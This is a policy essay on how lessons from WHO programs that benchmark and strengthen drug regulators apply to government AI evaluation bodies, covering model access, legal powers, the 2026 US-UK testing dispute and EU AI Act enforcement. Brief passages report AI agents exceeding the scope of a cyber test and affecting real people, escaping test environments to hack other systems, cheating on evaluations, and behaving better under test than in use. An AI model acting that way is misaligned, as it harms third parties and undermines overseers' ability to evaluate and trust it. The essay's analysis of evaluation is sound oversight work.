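# Building government capacity to evaluate AI: lessons from programs that strengthen drug regulators

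## What drug regulators and government AI evaluators do

A drug regulator, formally called a national regulatory authority, is the public body that approves, inspects and monitors medicines in a country. An AI evaluation body is a public body that tests frontier AI, which comprises the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dates back to a 1906 law, while the oldest AI evaluation bodies opened in 2023. Most governments that want to test frontier models still lack the staff, legal powers, model access or secure facilities to do so. Many countries have likewise long lacked the means to regulate medicines. Since 1997, the World Health Organization (WHO) has assessed drug regulators and helped the weaker ones improve. Its successes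 and failures are relevant to anyone who now has to build or judge an AI evaluation body.

### How a regulator follows a medicine

Regulation of a medicine starts years before the first sale. The company tests its molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and efficacy in patients (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). The regulator oversees the trials both to protect the participants and to make sure that the design is sound and nobody falsifies the data. The company then submits a dossier, a very large file of trial results and manufacturing data, which the regulator uses to decide whether the company may sell the drug.

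Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. The regulator requires the firm to test its product and can refuse to approve it, and these two powers reinforce each other. A regulator usually sets a higher standard for launch than the firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more trials and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm will soon apply again and has reason to behave well.

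A drug with a sound dossier can still be made in a dirty factory, so *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020) lists several functions beyond reviewing dossiers. The regulator licenses manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies. Its inspectors check factories against good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making drugs, and its laboratories test samples. For vaccines and a few other products, it also clears each batch before release. Once a medicine is on sale, the regulator collects and assesses reports of side effects, controls imports and looks for substandard or falsified products. It can require new warnings, order further trials or take the drug off the market.

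These later powers are weaker than the power to refuse approval. Moore and Furberg, cited by Carpenter and Ezell, found that five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the US research group AI Now Institute, likewise found that the agency's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on the market.

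Few countries can do all of this well. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues, most of them WHO staff, reported that 50 of the organization's 194 member states had a mature regulator, meaning one at either of the top two of four levels. Another 45 were at the second-lowest level and 99 at the lowest. For countries without a recent assessment, the WHO estimated the level from older ones. Weak regulators tend to have too few staff, fragmented structures and inadequate laws. Patients in countries with weak regulators wait longer for essential medicines, pay more for them and run a greater risk of getting fakes.

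The harm also crosses borders, because a factory may buy ingredients from several countries and ship the medicine to many more. A country that imports a vaccine depends on the regulator of the country that makes it, and the WHO's vetting program for vaccines requires that regulator to meet an acceptable standard. So in 1997 the WHO began to assess regulators' oversight of vaccines. It later added medicines, blood products and medical devices, each with its own questionnaire, and from 2013 it merged the questionnaires into the Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT). In May 2014 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states meet, adopted resolution WHA67.20, which called for more investment in strengthening regulators. Between 2016 and the end of 2019, 26 countries went through a formal assessment and another 54 scored themselves with the WHO's help.

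### Who tests frontier AI, and how

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under a reform announced in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Japan, Singapore, Korea, Canada and Australia also have institutes. All these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with France and Kenya. The network began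 in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK became its coordinator at that time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Government AI evaluators mainly run structured tests, called evaluations, of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A drug regulator mostly judges evidence that the company has produced at its own expense, whereas an AI evaluator usually runs the experiments itself. It therefore needs access to the model, computers, and staff who can do experiments.

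An AI evaluator first needs access to the model. If the model is closed, the evaluator can use the public version like any customer, but the developer must agree to anything more, such as a test before release or a version without the usual refusals. In the United States, developers grant this further access voluntarily. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that President Trump's June 2026 order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before they release it. Evaluators do not need the developer's consent to test an open-weight model, because the developer publishes its numerical parameters. The American center could assess GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, without Z.ai's agreement.

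The evaluator then has to decide what to measure. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the network's first guidance on good practice, completed that year. The guidance starts with defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. France's institute, writing for the network on how to work with scarce resources, recommends first identifying the decision that the result is meant to inform and what finding would change it. Singapore's institute discusses whether to test a model alone or the whole system that people use, including its tools, instructions and filters. Testing the whole system requires a realistic environment and a way to score both the result and how the system reached it.

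Running the test takes judgment. Scores depend on how long the model may work on each task, which tools it has and how many attempts count, so two institutes that set these differently can report different scores for the same model. Evaluators also have to elicit a capability, which means improving the prompts and tools until the model performs about as well as it can. A weak attempt at this can make a dangerous model look harmless. Evaluators then read the logs, because a failed task may mean that the model lacked the skill or that the test environment broke, and a success may mean that an agent found a way to cheat. CAISSI has published a research post on this kind of cheating. Some questions can only be answered with human subjects. CAISSI has published draft practices for measuring "uplift", roughly how much more people can do with an AI system than without it, and NIST is taking comments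 on them until February 22, 2027.

Evaluators test separately how hard a model's safeguards are to get around, because a model may be able to explain how to make a pathogen and yet refuse to do so. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as a malicious user might. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to bank stress tests and point out that a weakness of both is that testers look for disasters they have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training may also lead models to behave better under test than in use, a difficulty that bank stress tests do not have.

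The last step is the report. Canada's institute argues for stating an evaluation's purpose and method as openly as possible while withholding some details, such as test questions on biological weapons or the wording of successful attacks. Withholding them protects the public. It also keeps the test useful, because questions that circulate online can end up in the next model's training data and make its score unreliable. Drug regulators don't have this second problem, since publishing one trial doesn't compromise the next.

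### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Calls to regulate AI the way governments regulate drugs are common. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, proposed an approval system like the FDA's in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. More cautious studies have tried to identify which parts of the FDA's approach are worth borrowing. *Mission critical* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, acknowledges that AI has no perfect analogue and looks to medicines, food, transport and energy for partial lessons. The institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applies the FDA's oversight, chiefly of medical devices, to foundation models, the general models that other companies build products on.

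AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, and draws its lessons from specific features of the FDA. One is that companies cannot sell a drug without approval, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate, whereas large technology firms can budget for fines. Another is the end point, an outcome that the regulator and the company agree on in advance as the measure of success. If the real outcome would take years to observe, they may accept a substitute, such as a shrinking tumor. AI Now also stresses that requiring evidence created knowledge. Companies had to study how their drugs worked in order to sell them, and a field of expertise grew around the results. This is encouraging for a new evaluation body, though the process took decades in medicine.

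The most forceful objection to an FDA-style approval process for AI is that it would cause delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the policy newsletter Out of Control, points out that the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after Europe did and took another ten to approve it for high blood pressure. It cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. It adds that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months and that large firms would cope with an approval process far better than start-ups. These drawbacks are real, but the FDA also prevented harm by refusing to approve thalidomide, which other countries had allowed on the market and which caused severe birth defects. More importantly, although the essay opposes giving the government power to block models, it supports voluntary tests and technical standards, which also require competent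 government evaluators.

A second objection applies to testing with or without a veto. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use and measurable end points, while a frontier model has no single use and changes often. Defenders of the comparison largely accept this. AI Now thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications best, because nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug reviewers mostly know which harms to look for, and that harms such as liver damage have established measurements and known probabilities. Many of the harms people fear from AI have no known probabilities, and there are others nobody has thought of yet. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for AI approval are not yet in place, but they do not rule out approval.

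Others prefer different models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, discusses a body like FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry polices itself under government supervision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows its hazard levels from nuclear facilities and biology laboratories and its resident examiners from banking. These may well be better guides to what the rules for AI companies should be. But governments also need the capacity to carry out such rules, and the long effort to strengthen drug regulators offers lessons on building it, even for someone who doesn't want an FDA for AI.

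### Four questions to ask of any borrowed mechanism

Whether a practice from drug regulation will work for AI depends on whether the thing being assessed is stable and identifiable, whether the assessor can compel evidence, and whether there is an agreed method and a trusted referee.

A drug's molecule is the same in Ghana as in Germany and will be the same next year, so one country's regulator can use another's findings, provided that inspectors monitor the factories. A saved version of an AI model does not change either, but developers replace versions, and customers retrain them or connect them to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell note that either step can change the risk. A test result may therefore be accurate for the version tested but of little use to a second country whose citizens are using a different version or a modified one.

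A drug regulator can withhold approval until the company supplies the missing evidence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI works by voluntary agreement. A developer that declines to share an unreleased model does not risk being denied a license. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has legislation behind it.

AI evaluators have moved fastest on methods, though they started from very little. Drug reviewers inherited phased trials and accepted statistical methods, while the AI network has one guidance document and CAISSI's practices for uplift are still a draft. The White House settled a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until the framework is published, evaluators in other countries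 cannot adopt or criticize its methods.

The WHO judges whether drug regulators are competent, and other governments accept its verdicts. AI evaluators have no equivalent referee. The AI network has so far produced guidance, discussion papers and joint exercises, and one of its own members coordinates it. CAISI would be an awkward judge of other countries' institutes because its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and securing US dominance of international standards. For now, a government that wants to use another country's evaluation has to decide for itself whether the evaluator is competent.

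## Deciding what the body must do and what powers it needs

A government setting up an AI evaluation body must first decide how it will use the findings. It may want advice for ministers, warnings that help developers fix a model before release, or evidence on which it can order a company to withdraw a model. The tests are much the same for each use, but the legal powers the body needs are different. If it only advises, it can work with whatever companies agree to show it, but if its findings may cost a company money, it needs the power to demand evidence that companies would rather withhold.

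### How the power to refuse approval produces evidence

A company cannot sell a medicine without approval, so a drug regulator rarely has to force it to hand over its data. If the dossier has a gap, the regulator points it out and waits. A medicine that would earn $1 billion a year loses about $2.7 million in sales for each day of delay, and the company may never recover those sales because its patent keeps running. The company also has to show that the medicine is safe and effective, so the regulator can refuse approval when evidence is missing, without proving that the medicine is dangerous.

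This power gives a company with a bad trial result more reason to hide it, so drug regulators also inspect trials and factories. The power lasts only until the medicine is on sale. After that, the company loses little by delaying, and the regulator has to take the initiative. This helps explain why Moore and Furberg found that most of the promised follow-up studies were unfinished.

An AI evaluation body with no say over release starts in that weaker position, though it has other ways of getting evidence. Developers may cooperate because they get free expert testing and can tell customers that a government has examined the model. The government can also set conditions as a large customer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese procurement guideline that requires checks on generative AI before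 release and again after a major model update, but it binds only companies that sell to the government. Existing regulators have some leverage too. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, and a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its license. These routes are quick because the authority already exists, but they mostly cover the product that a bank or ministry uses rather than the model before its release.

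### What access each task needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access, which are how much of the model an evaluator can use and inspect, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal computations and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples).

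An evaluator can test a "helpful-only" version of a model, one that does not refuse requests, through an ordinary interface, without seeing the model's internals. This may be the most valuable access a developer can offer for measuring dangerous capabilities, because a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. But a body that asks for a model without safeguards also becomes responsible for containing it. UK AISI had this kind of access when it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the tests ran without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice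 then but no longer is.

Few tasks require a copy of the model's numerical parameters, or weights. A developer can offer white-box tools through a controlled interface that lets the evaluator run its analyses but not download the model. With a copy, a government could run secret tests on its own computers, but guarding that copy would be a serious burden. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, thinks even the developers could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

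Evaluators also need enough time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest assessments on their scale take more than 20 working days, which leaves time to design tests for the particular model and repeat those that went wrong. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information for a large jump in capability. They reserve white-box access and comprehensive information for cases such as a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the result. By that reasoning, a body with the power to stop a release needs deeper access than one that only gives advice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and Charnock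 and colleagues offer their three levels as one way to define it.

Applied to the work of a public body, these distinctions lead to roughly the following requirements.

| Task | Access to the model | Other evidence | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking models already on sale | Public interface, or published weights | Developer's public reports | None beyond a customer's rights |
| Measuring dangerous capabilities before release | Interface to the unreleased model, without safeguards | Developer's own test results | Developer's consent, or a right to access before release |
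| Testing safeguards | Interface to the version that customers will get | Description of the filters and their known weaknesses | Developer's consent, or a right of access |
| Looking for concealed abilities | Internal computations and fine-tuning, through a controlled interface | Details of training | Developer's consent, or a right that extends beyond the public interface |
| Checking a developer's safety claims | Continued access to the version the developer tested | Internal test records and deployment plans | Power to demand documents, with penalties for false answers |
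| Investigating an incident | The version involved | Logs and internal reports | Duty on developers to report incidents and keep records |
| Ordering a change or withdrawal | As much as the dispute requires | Evidence that would survive an appeal | Power to restrict sales and impose fines |

Any government with competent staff can do the first task. The rest depend on the developer's consent or on legislation, and the UK, the United States and the EU have each taken a different approach.

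### The British model: access by consent

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only new legislation could give it one. Even so, leading developers have let it test models before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in those tests. The Mythos 5 tests show that voluntary access can go well beyond what a customer gets.

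Developers decide which models to submit to UK AISI, when, and for how long. UK AISI also cannot make a company change a model, however bad the results. If it finds a serious flaw a few days before a launch, it can only tell the developer and the government. This arrangement suits a body meant to learn about frontier AI and advise, but it is a poor basis for promising the public that no dangerous model will reach the market.

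### The American model: a voluntary process under pressure

The United States also began with voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and the government added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to share frontier models up to 30 days before release and sets up classified benchmarking, a program of tests that the government keeps secret. The order also rules out turning the voluntary process into a licensing regime, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* explains.

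Events that month made the process look less voluntary. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, which then withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the White House next asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few government-approved partners, and that OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In late June, OpenAI executives said that the voluntary framework promised in the order did not yet exist.

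By July both companies needed government approval for the lists of partners that got early access to their models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter told CNBC otherwise. In August the administration met technology leaders to settle a review process for closed models only, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Unless the developer chose to share an open-weight model early, American evaluators could then test it only after its release, when it can no longer be recalled.

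The United States therefore has some of the leverage of a drug regulator without a law that provides for approval. A company that has just seen a competitor withdraw its best models has good reason to agree to a government request. But a drug company can read in advance what evidence the regulator expects and can challenge a refusal, while AI developers have had no published standard to meet. The White House and the Commerce Department also hold more of this leverage than the government's AI evaluators do, so it may be used for purposes other than testing.

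### The 17-day withholding

In September 2026, British dependence on goodwill came into conflict with American leverage. On September 9, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that, for the first time, UK AISI had not taken part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic announced that it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organizations and working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

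On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Two days later, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Its stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). That concern is reasonable for a model that can find weaknesses in software. But a senior official also told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies", and described the review as standing policy for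 every new frontier model.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on September 25. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the company's model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

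On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, also drawing on the Telegraph, attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and writes that the restored access covers Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

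Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1, with at least 32 days between Kelly's first report and the reversal. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, while Politico, Reuters and Bloomberg's British source describe a request. A request would be more worrying for other governments, because it would mean the United States could interrupt the work of the best-funded body of its kind without using any legal power.

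The reversal removed an American objection but gave UK AISI no right to access a model. A British law might have helped, because the companies would have had to weigh a British legal duty against an American request. Even with such a law, if the United States had used export controls, as it did in June, the companies would have faced conflicting legal orders, with the stricter one coming from the country where most of their staff and computers are. Governments that depend on American models therefore need an understanding with the US government as well as with the developers.

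### The European model: access by law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers and gives the Commission powers, which it exercises through the EU AI Office. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to run adversarial tests on the model, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, though the provider can argue that its model is an exception.

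Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 91, it can demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. For these evaluations, the Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint outside experts to carry them out. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

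Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access or ignores such a measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. A firm that size could still treat the fine as a cost of doing business, which is the weakness of fines that the AI Now Institute identified, but it would find the loss of the European market harder to budget for.

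These are the strongest powers of any AI evaluation body, but they are weaker than a drug regulator's. A provider can put a model on the market without the Commission's approval, so the AI Office has to build a case, and delay generally favors the company. Article 55 also leaves the mandatory testing to the provider and, as Schwab and colleagues note, does not require a third party. They cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

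The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The cases could clarify the law's scope. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the EU's powers will be weakest before release, when voluntary access has given UK AISI its best opportunities.

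### What twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer have done

Most governments have neither a market like the EU's nor a frontier developer at home. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer at home, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya, Korea and the UK. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They kept a law, guideline, strategy or bill only if it defined general-purpose AI or a class of it, such as generative AI, or addressed risks specific to it. They then divided each document into provisions and sorted these into four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and incident reporting. They recorded an area as empty only after a completed search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for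 every jurisdiction.

The search produced 382 provisions from 101 documents. Only 85, or 22 percent, were in binding law. The EU and Brazil together had more than half of those, while ten jurisdictions had none. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six, or about 4 percent, were binding. Two of those six, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's AI law, require the company that built the model to evaluate it. The paper's abstract counts only the EU, but its detailed findings include Korea. Self-assessment appears in 90 of the 136 provisions, so the company or agency usually tests its own system. Many documents name a type of test without specifying what counts as passing.

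Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU AI Office can act on what it finds. The others can only publish their results or send them to a ministry. This is like having a laboratory that can identify a contaminated medicine but no authority that can take it off the shelves. Sometimes another agency could act on the findings, but Schwab and colleagues found few legal links between testing institutes and the regulators that enforce the rules.

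The mapping covers what documents require, which can differ from what companies do. For example, a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The researchers also left out defense and national security instruments, which may matter a good deal here because evaluators spend much of their time on hacking and weapons. They built their categories partly from the EU's Act, so the EU was bound to score well on coverage. The finding about evaluation bodies is more reliable because it depends mainly on whether the law gives an institute enforcement powers.

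### Building capacity first or legislating first

Most governments that have acted on AI evaluation have created an institution and postponed making testing mandatory. Schwab and colleagues found 23 provisions that set up institutes, testing toolkits and the like without requiring anyone to have an AI system tested.

The best argument for this order is that a government can start now. A minister can open an institute without waiting for parliament, whereas Brazil's AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years and Chile's since 2024. Experience with testing should also lead to better law. The EU and Korea both use the amount of computing in training to decide which models need closer attention, but Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. People who have tested many models can better judge whether such a threshold picks out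 the dangerous ones. Developers may also be more open with a body that cannot punish them. UK AISI received a model without its cyber safeguards, and the developer might have been less willing to provide it if the institute could have used the results to impose a fine.

Voluntary cooperation, however, is least dependable when a government most needs it. A developer can withhold the model that worries it most, and a foreign government can intervene, as the United States did in September. Companies used to a voluntary arrangement may also resist when a government later tries to make it compulsory. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Passing the law first can also give a body time to prepare, which matters because a right to access a model is of little use without enough people to test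 it. The EU adopted its Act in 2024, and the Commission's enforcement powers began two years later. Even that may not have been long enough, since the Commission plans to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, after the powers took effect.

The government could resolve much of this disagreement by separating the power to obtain documents and test models from the power to restrict them. A short law could grant the first power when the body opens, before anyone has settled how dangerous is too dangerous, and set penalties for refusing access or giving false information. The body could still work by agreement with developers most of the time. The power to restrict models can come later because it requires agreed standards, experienced staff and a way to appeal. The main drawback of this approach is that developers may become more guarded once their answers have legal consequences. The law could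 reduce that risk by limiting how the government may use material that companies share voluntarily.

A right of access is less useful to a country with a small market, because the developer can decline to offer its model there, much as a drug company can decide that a small country is not worth an application. Leicht concludes that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people and companies use AI within their borders. That is probably the right place for a small country to start. It can write testing requirements into government contracts, work through its bank and telecoms regulators, and test open-weight models without anyone's permission.

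## How the WHO scores a drug regulator

A government that has given a body its powers needs to know whether the body can use them, and so does any foreign government considering relying on its work. For a long time drug regulators had no common way to show this. According to the Gates Foundation's *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool*, nobody had agreed on "what good looks like", so weaker regulators had no reliable way to improve or to get credit for improving. The foundation helped pay for the Global Benchmarking Tool (GBT), which the WHO created to address this problem. The tool is a 350-page document, now in its sixth revision, and a separate manual sets out the rules for using it (WHO, 2023).

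The WHO treats scoring as one part of a five-step program for strengthening regulators:

1. The WHO develops the GBT and keeps it up to date.
2. It assesses a country's regulatory system with the tool.
3. The regulator and the assessors write an institutional development plan, the list of actions by which the regulator is to close the gaps.
4. The WHO and its partners help with training, technical advice and contacts with other regulators.
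5. The WHO monitors progress and records the results.

Donors, development organizations and mature regulators coordinate their help through a network called the Coalition of Interested Parties. They use the plan from step 3 to decide what to pay for, and the WHO calls that plan the key output of the assessment.

### What the tool covers

The GBT scores a country's whole regulatory system, which may consist of several institutions. One agency may approve medicines while a university center collects reports of side effects and a separate laboratory tests samples. Patients need all of this work done, whichever institution does it, so the WHO assesses the institutions together and checks whether the law makes clear who does what.

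Assessors first examine the overall system, including its laws, governance, staff and money. They then examine seven functions that apply to every kind of medical product:

- registration and marketing authorization, which means reviewing products and approving them for sale
- vigilance, or tracking side effects
- market surveillance and control
- licensing of manufacturers, distributors and other establishments
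- inspection
- laboratory testing
- oversight of clinical trials

Some products require additional regulatory functions, such as batch release for vaccines, and there are others for blood and its associated devices. A country can ask the WHO to assess how it regulates medicines, vaccines, blood products, medical devices or some combination.

Each function has indicators, which are divided into sub-indicators, the smallest items that the GBT scores. An assessment covers more than 250 of these criteria, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Achieves Major Milestone in Medicines Regulation Reaching WHO Maturity Level 3*. Every sub-indicator has a fact sheet that explains its purpose, the evidence an assessor should request and how to score it.

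The WHO also sorts the indicators into nine categories that cut across the functions:

1. laws, rules and official guidance
2. how the regulator is organized and governed
3. policies and long-term plans
4. leadership, including in a crisis
5. openness and accountability to the public
6. control of quality and risk
7. the steps of the regulatory work itself
8. staff, money, equipment and other resources
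9. tracking of progress and results

A government can use these categories to see whether its inspectors, laboratory and trial reviewers share a problem, such as a staff shortage or a gap in the law.

The GBT mostly covers what a regulator has (laws, money, people), the procedures it follows and what those procedures are meant to produce. It requires staff to be competent but generally does not test them. The WHO judges competence indirectly from the regulator's output, or by sending observers to watch inspectors at work. It also offers regulators an optional form with 56 quantities to fill in, such as the annual budget, the number of full-time inspectors and the number of factory inspections in the past year. None of these numbers affects the level. Finding out whether a high level predicts good performance therefore requires separate evidence.

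### How sub-indicators add up to a level

An assessor gives each sub-indicator one of four scores. "Not implemented" counts as 0 and means that the regulator has produced no evidence of progress. "Ongoing implementation" counts as 0.25 and means that work has begun or that only some components are in place. "Partially implemented" counts as 0.75 and, despite the name, under the general rules it describes something that is fully in place but too new to have much of a track record. "Fully implemented" counts as 1 and requires evidence of consistent practice over time, so a regulator cannot get full marks for a procedure it adopted a month before the visit, even an excellent one.

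Some sub-indicators do not apply to every country. When an assessor marks one as "not applicable", it is removed from the denominator, so a function with 20 sub-indicators is scored out of 18 if two do not apply. A regulator could abuse this option to exclude its weak areas from the score, so the WHO allows it only where the fact sheet permits it, and requires a written explanation of why leaving the item out does no harm.

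Each sub-indicator belongs to one of the four maturity levels. The WHO adapted the levels from ISO 9004, an international standard on quality management. European medicines agencies had used a similar idea to assess one another since 2004. The table gives the requirements for each level. "Under way" means a score of "ongoing" or "partial".

| Level | WHO's description | Equivalent in ISO 9004 | What a function needs |
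|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | No formal approach | Nothing, since no function can score lower |
| 2 | An evolving system that partially performs essential functions | Reactive approach | 95% of level 1 and 2 sub-indicators fully implemented and the other 5% under way |
| 3 | A stable, well-functioning and integrated system | Stable formal system approach | All level 1 and 2 sub-indicators and 90% of level 3 fully implemented, with the other 10% under way |
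| 4 | Advanced performance and continuous improvement | Continual improvement emphasized | All level 1, 2 and 3 sub-indicators and 80% of level 4 fully implemented, with the other 20% under way |

A regulator cannot reach level 2, 3 or 4 if any item at or below that level is rated "not implemented". If it reaches level 3 with some items unfinished, it must also have a plan to complete them within a year.

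Two rules largely determine the result. First, the levels are cumulative, so advanced work cannot make up for missing basics. A regulator with excellent continuous improvement but an incomplete legal basis stays at a low level. Second, the overall level is that of the weakest function. A country at level 4 in everything except laboratory testing, where it is at level 1, is at level 1 overall. This is harsh, but it reflects how medicines harm people, since a careful review of a dossier does not protect patients from a contaminated batch that nobody can test.

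The WHO gives the example of the registration function, which has six sub-indicators at level 1 and two at level 2. Five percent of eight is 0.4, and the WHO rounds any result below one up to one, so one sub-indicator may be unfinished. The function reaches level 2 if seven of the eight are fully implemented and the last is ongoing, but it stays at level 1 if the last is not implemented. The average score is 90.6 percent in the first case and 87.5 percent in the second, but the level depends on how many sub-indicators fall short and by how much, not on the average. An ongoing sub-indicator, which scores 0.25, and a partially implemented one, which scores 0.75, count the same toward the level.

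Rounding up could let a regulator leave one basic item unfinished in every function, so the WHO also applies the 5 percent limit to the level 1 and 2 sub-indicators of all functions together. The one unfinished item in registration would be acceptable at level 2, but it would by itself keep the function from reaching level 3.

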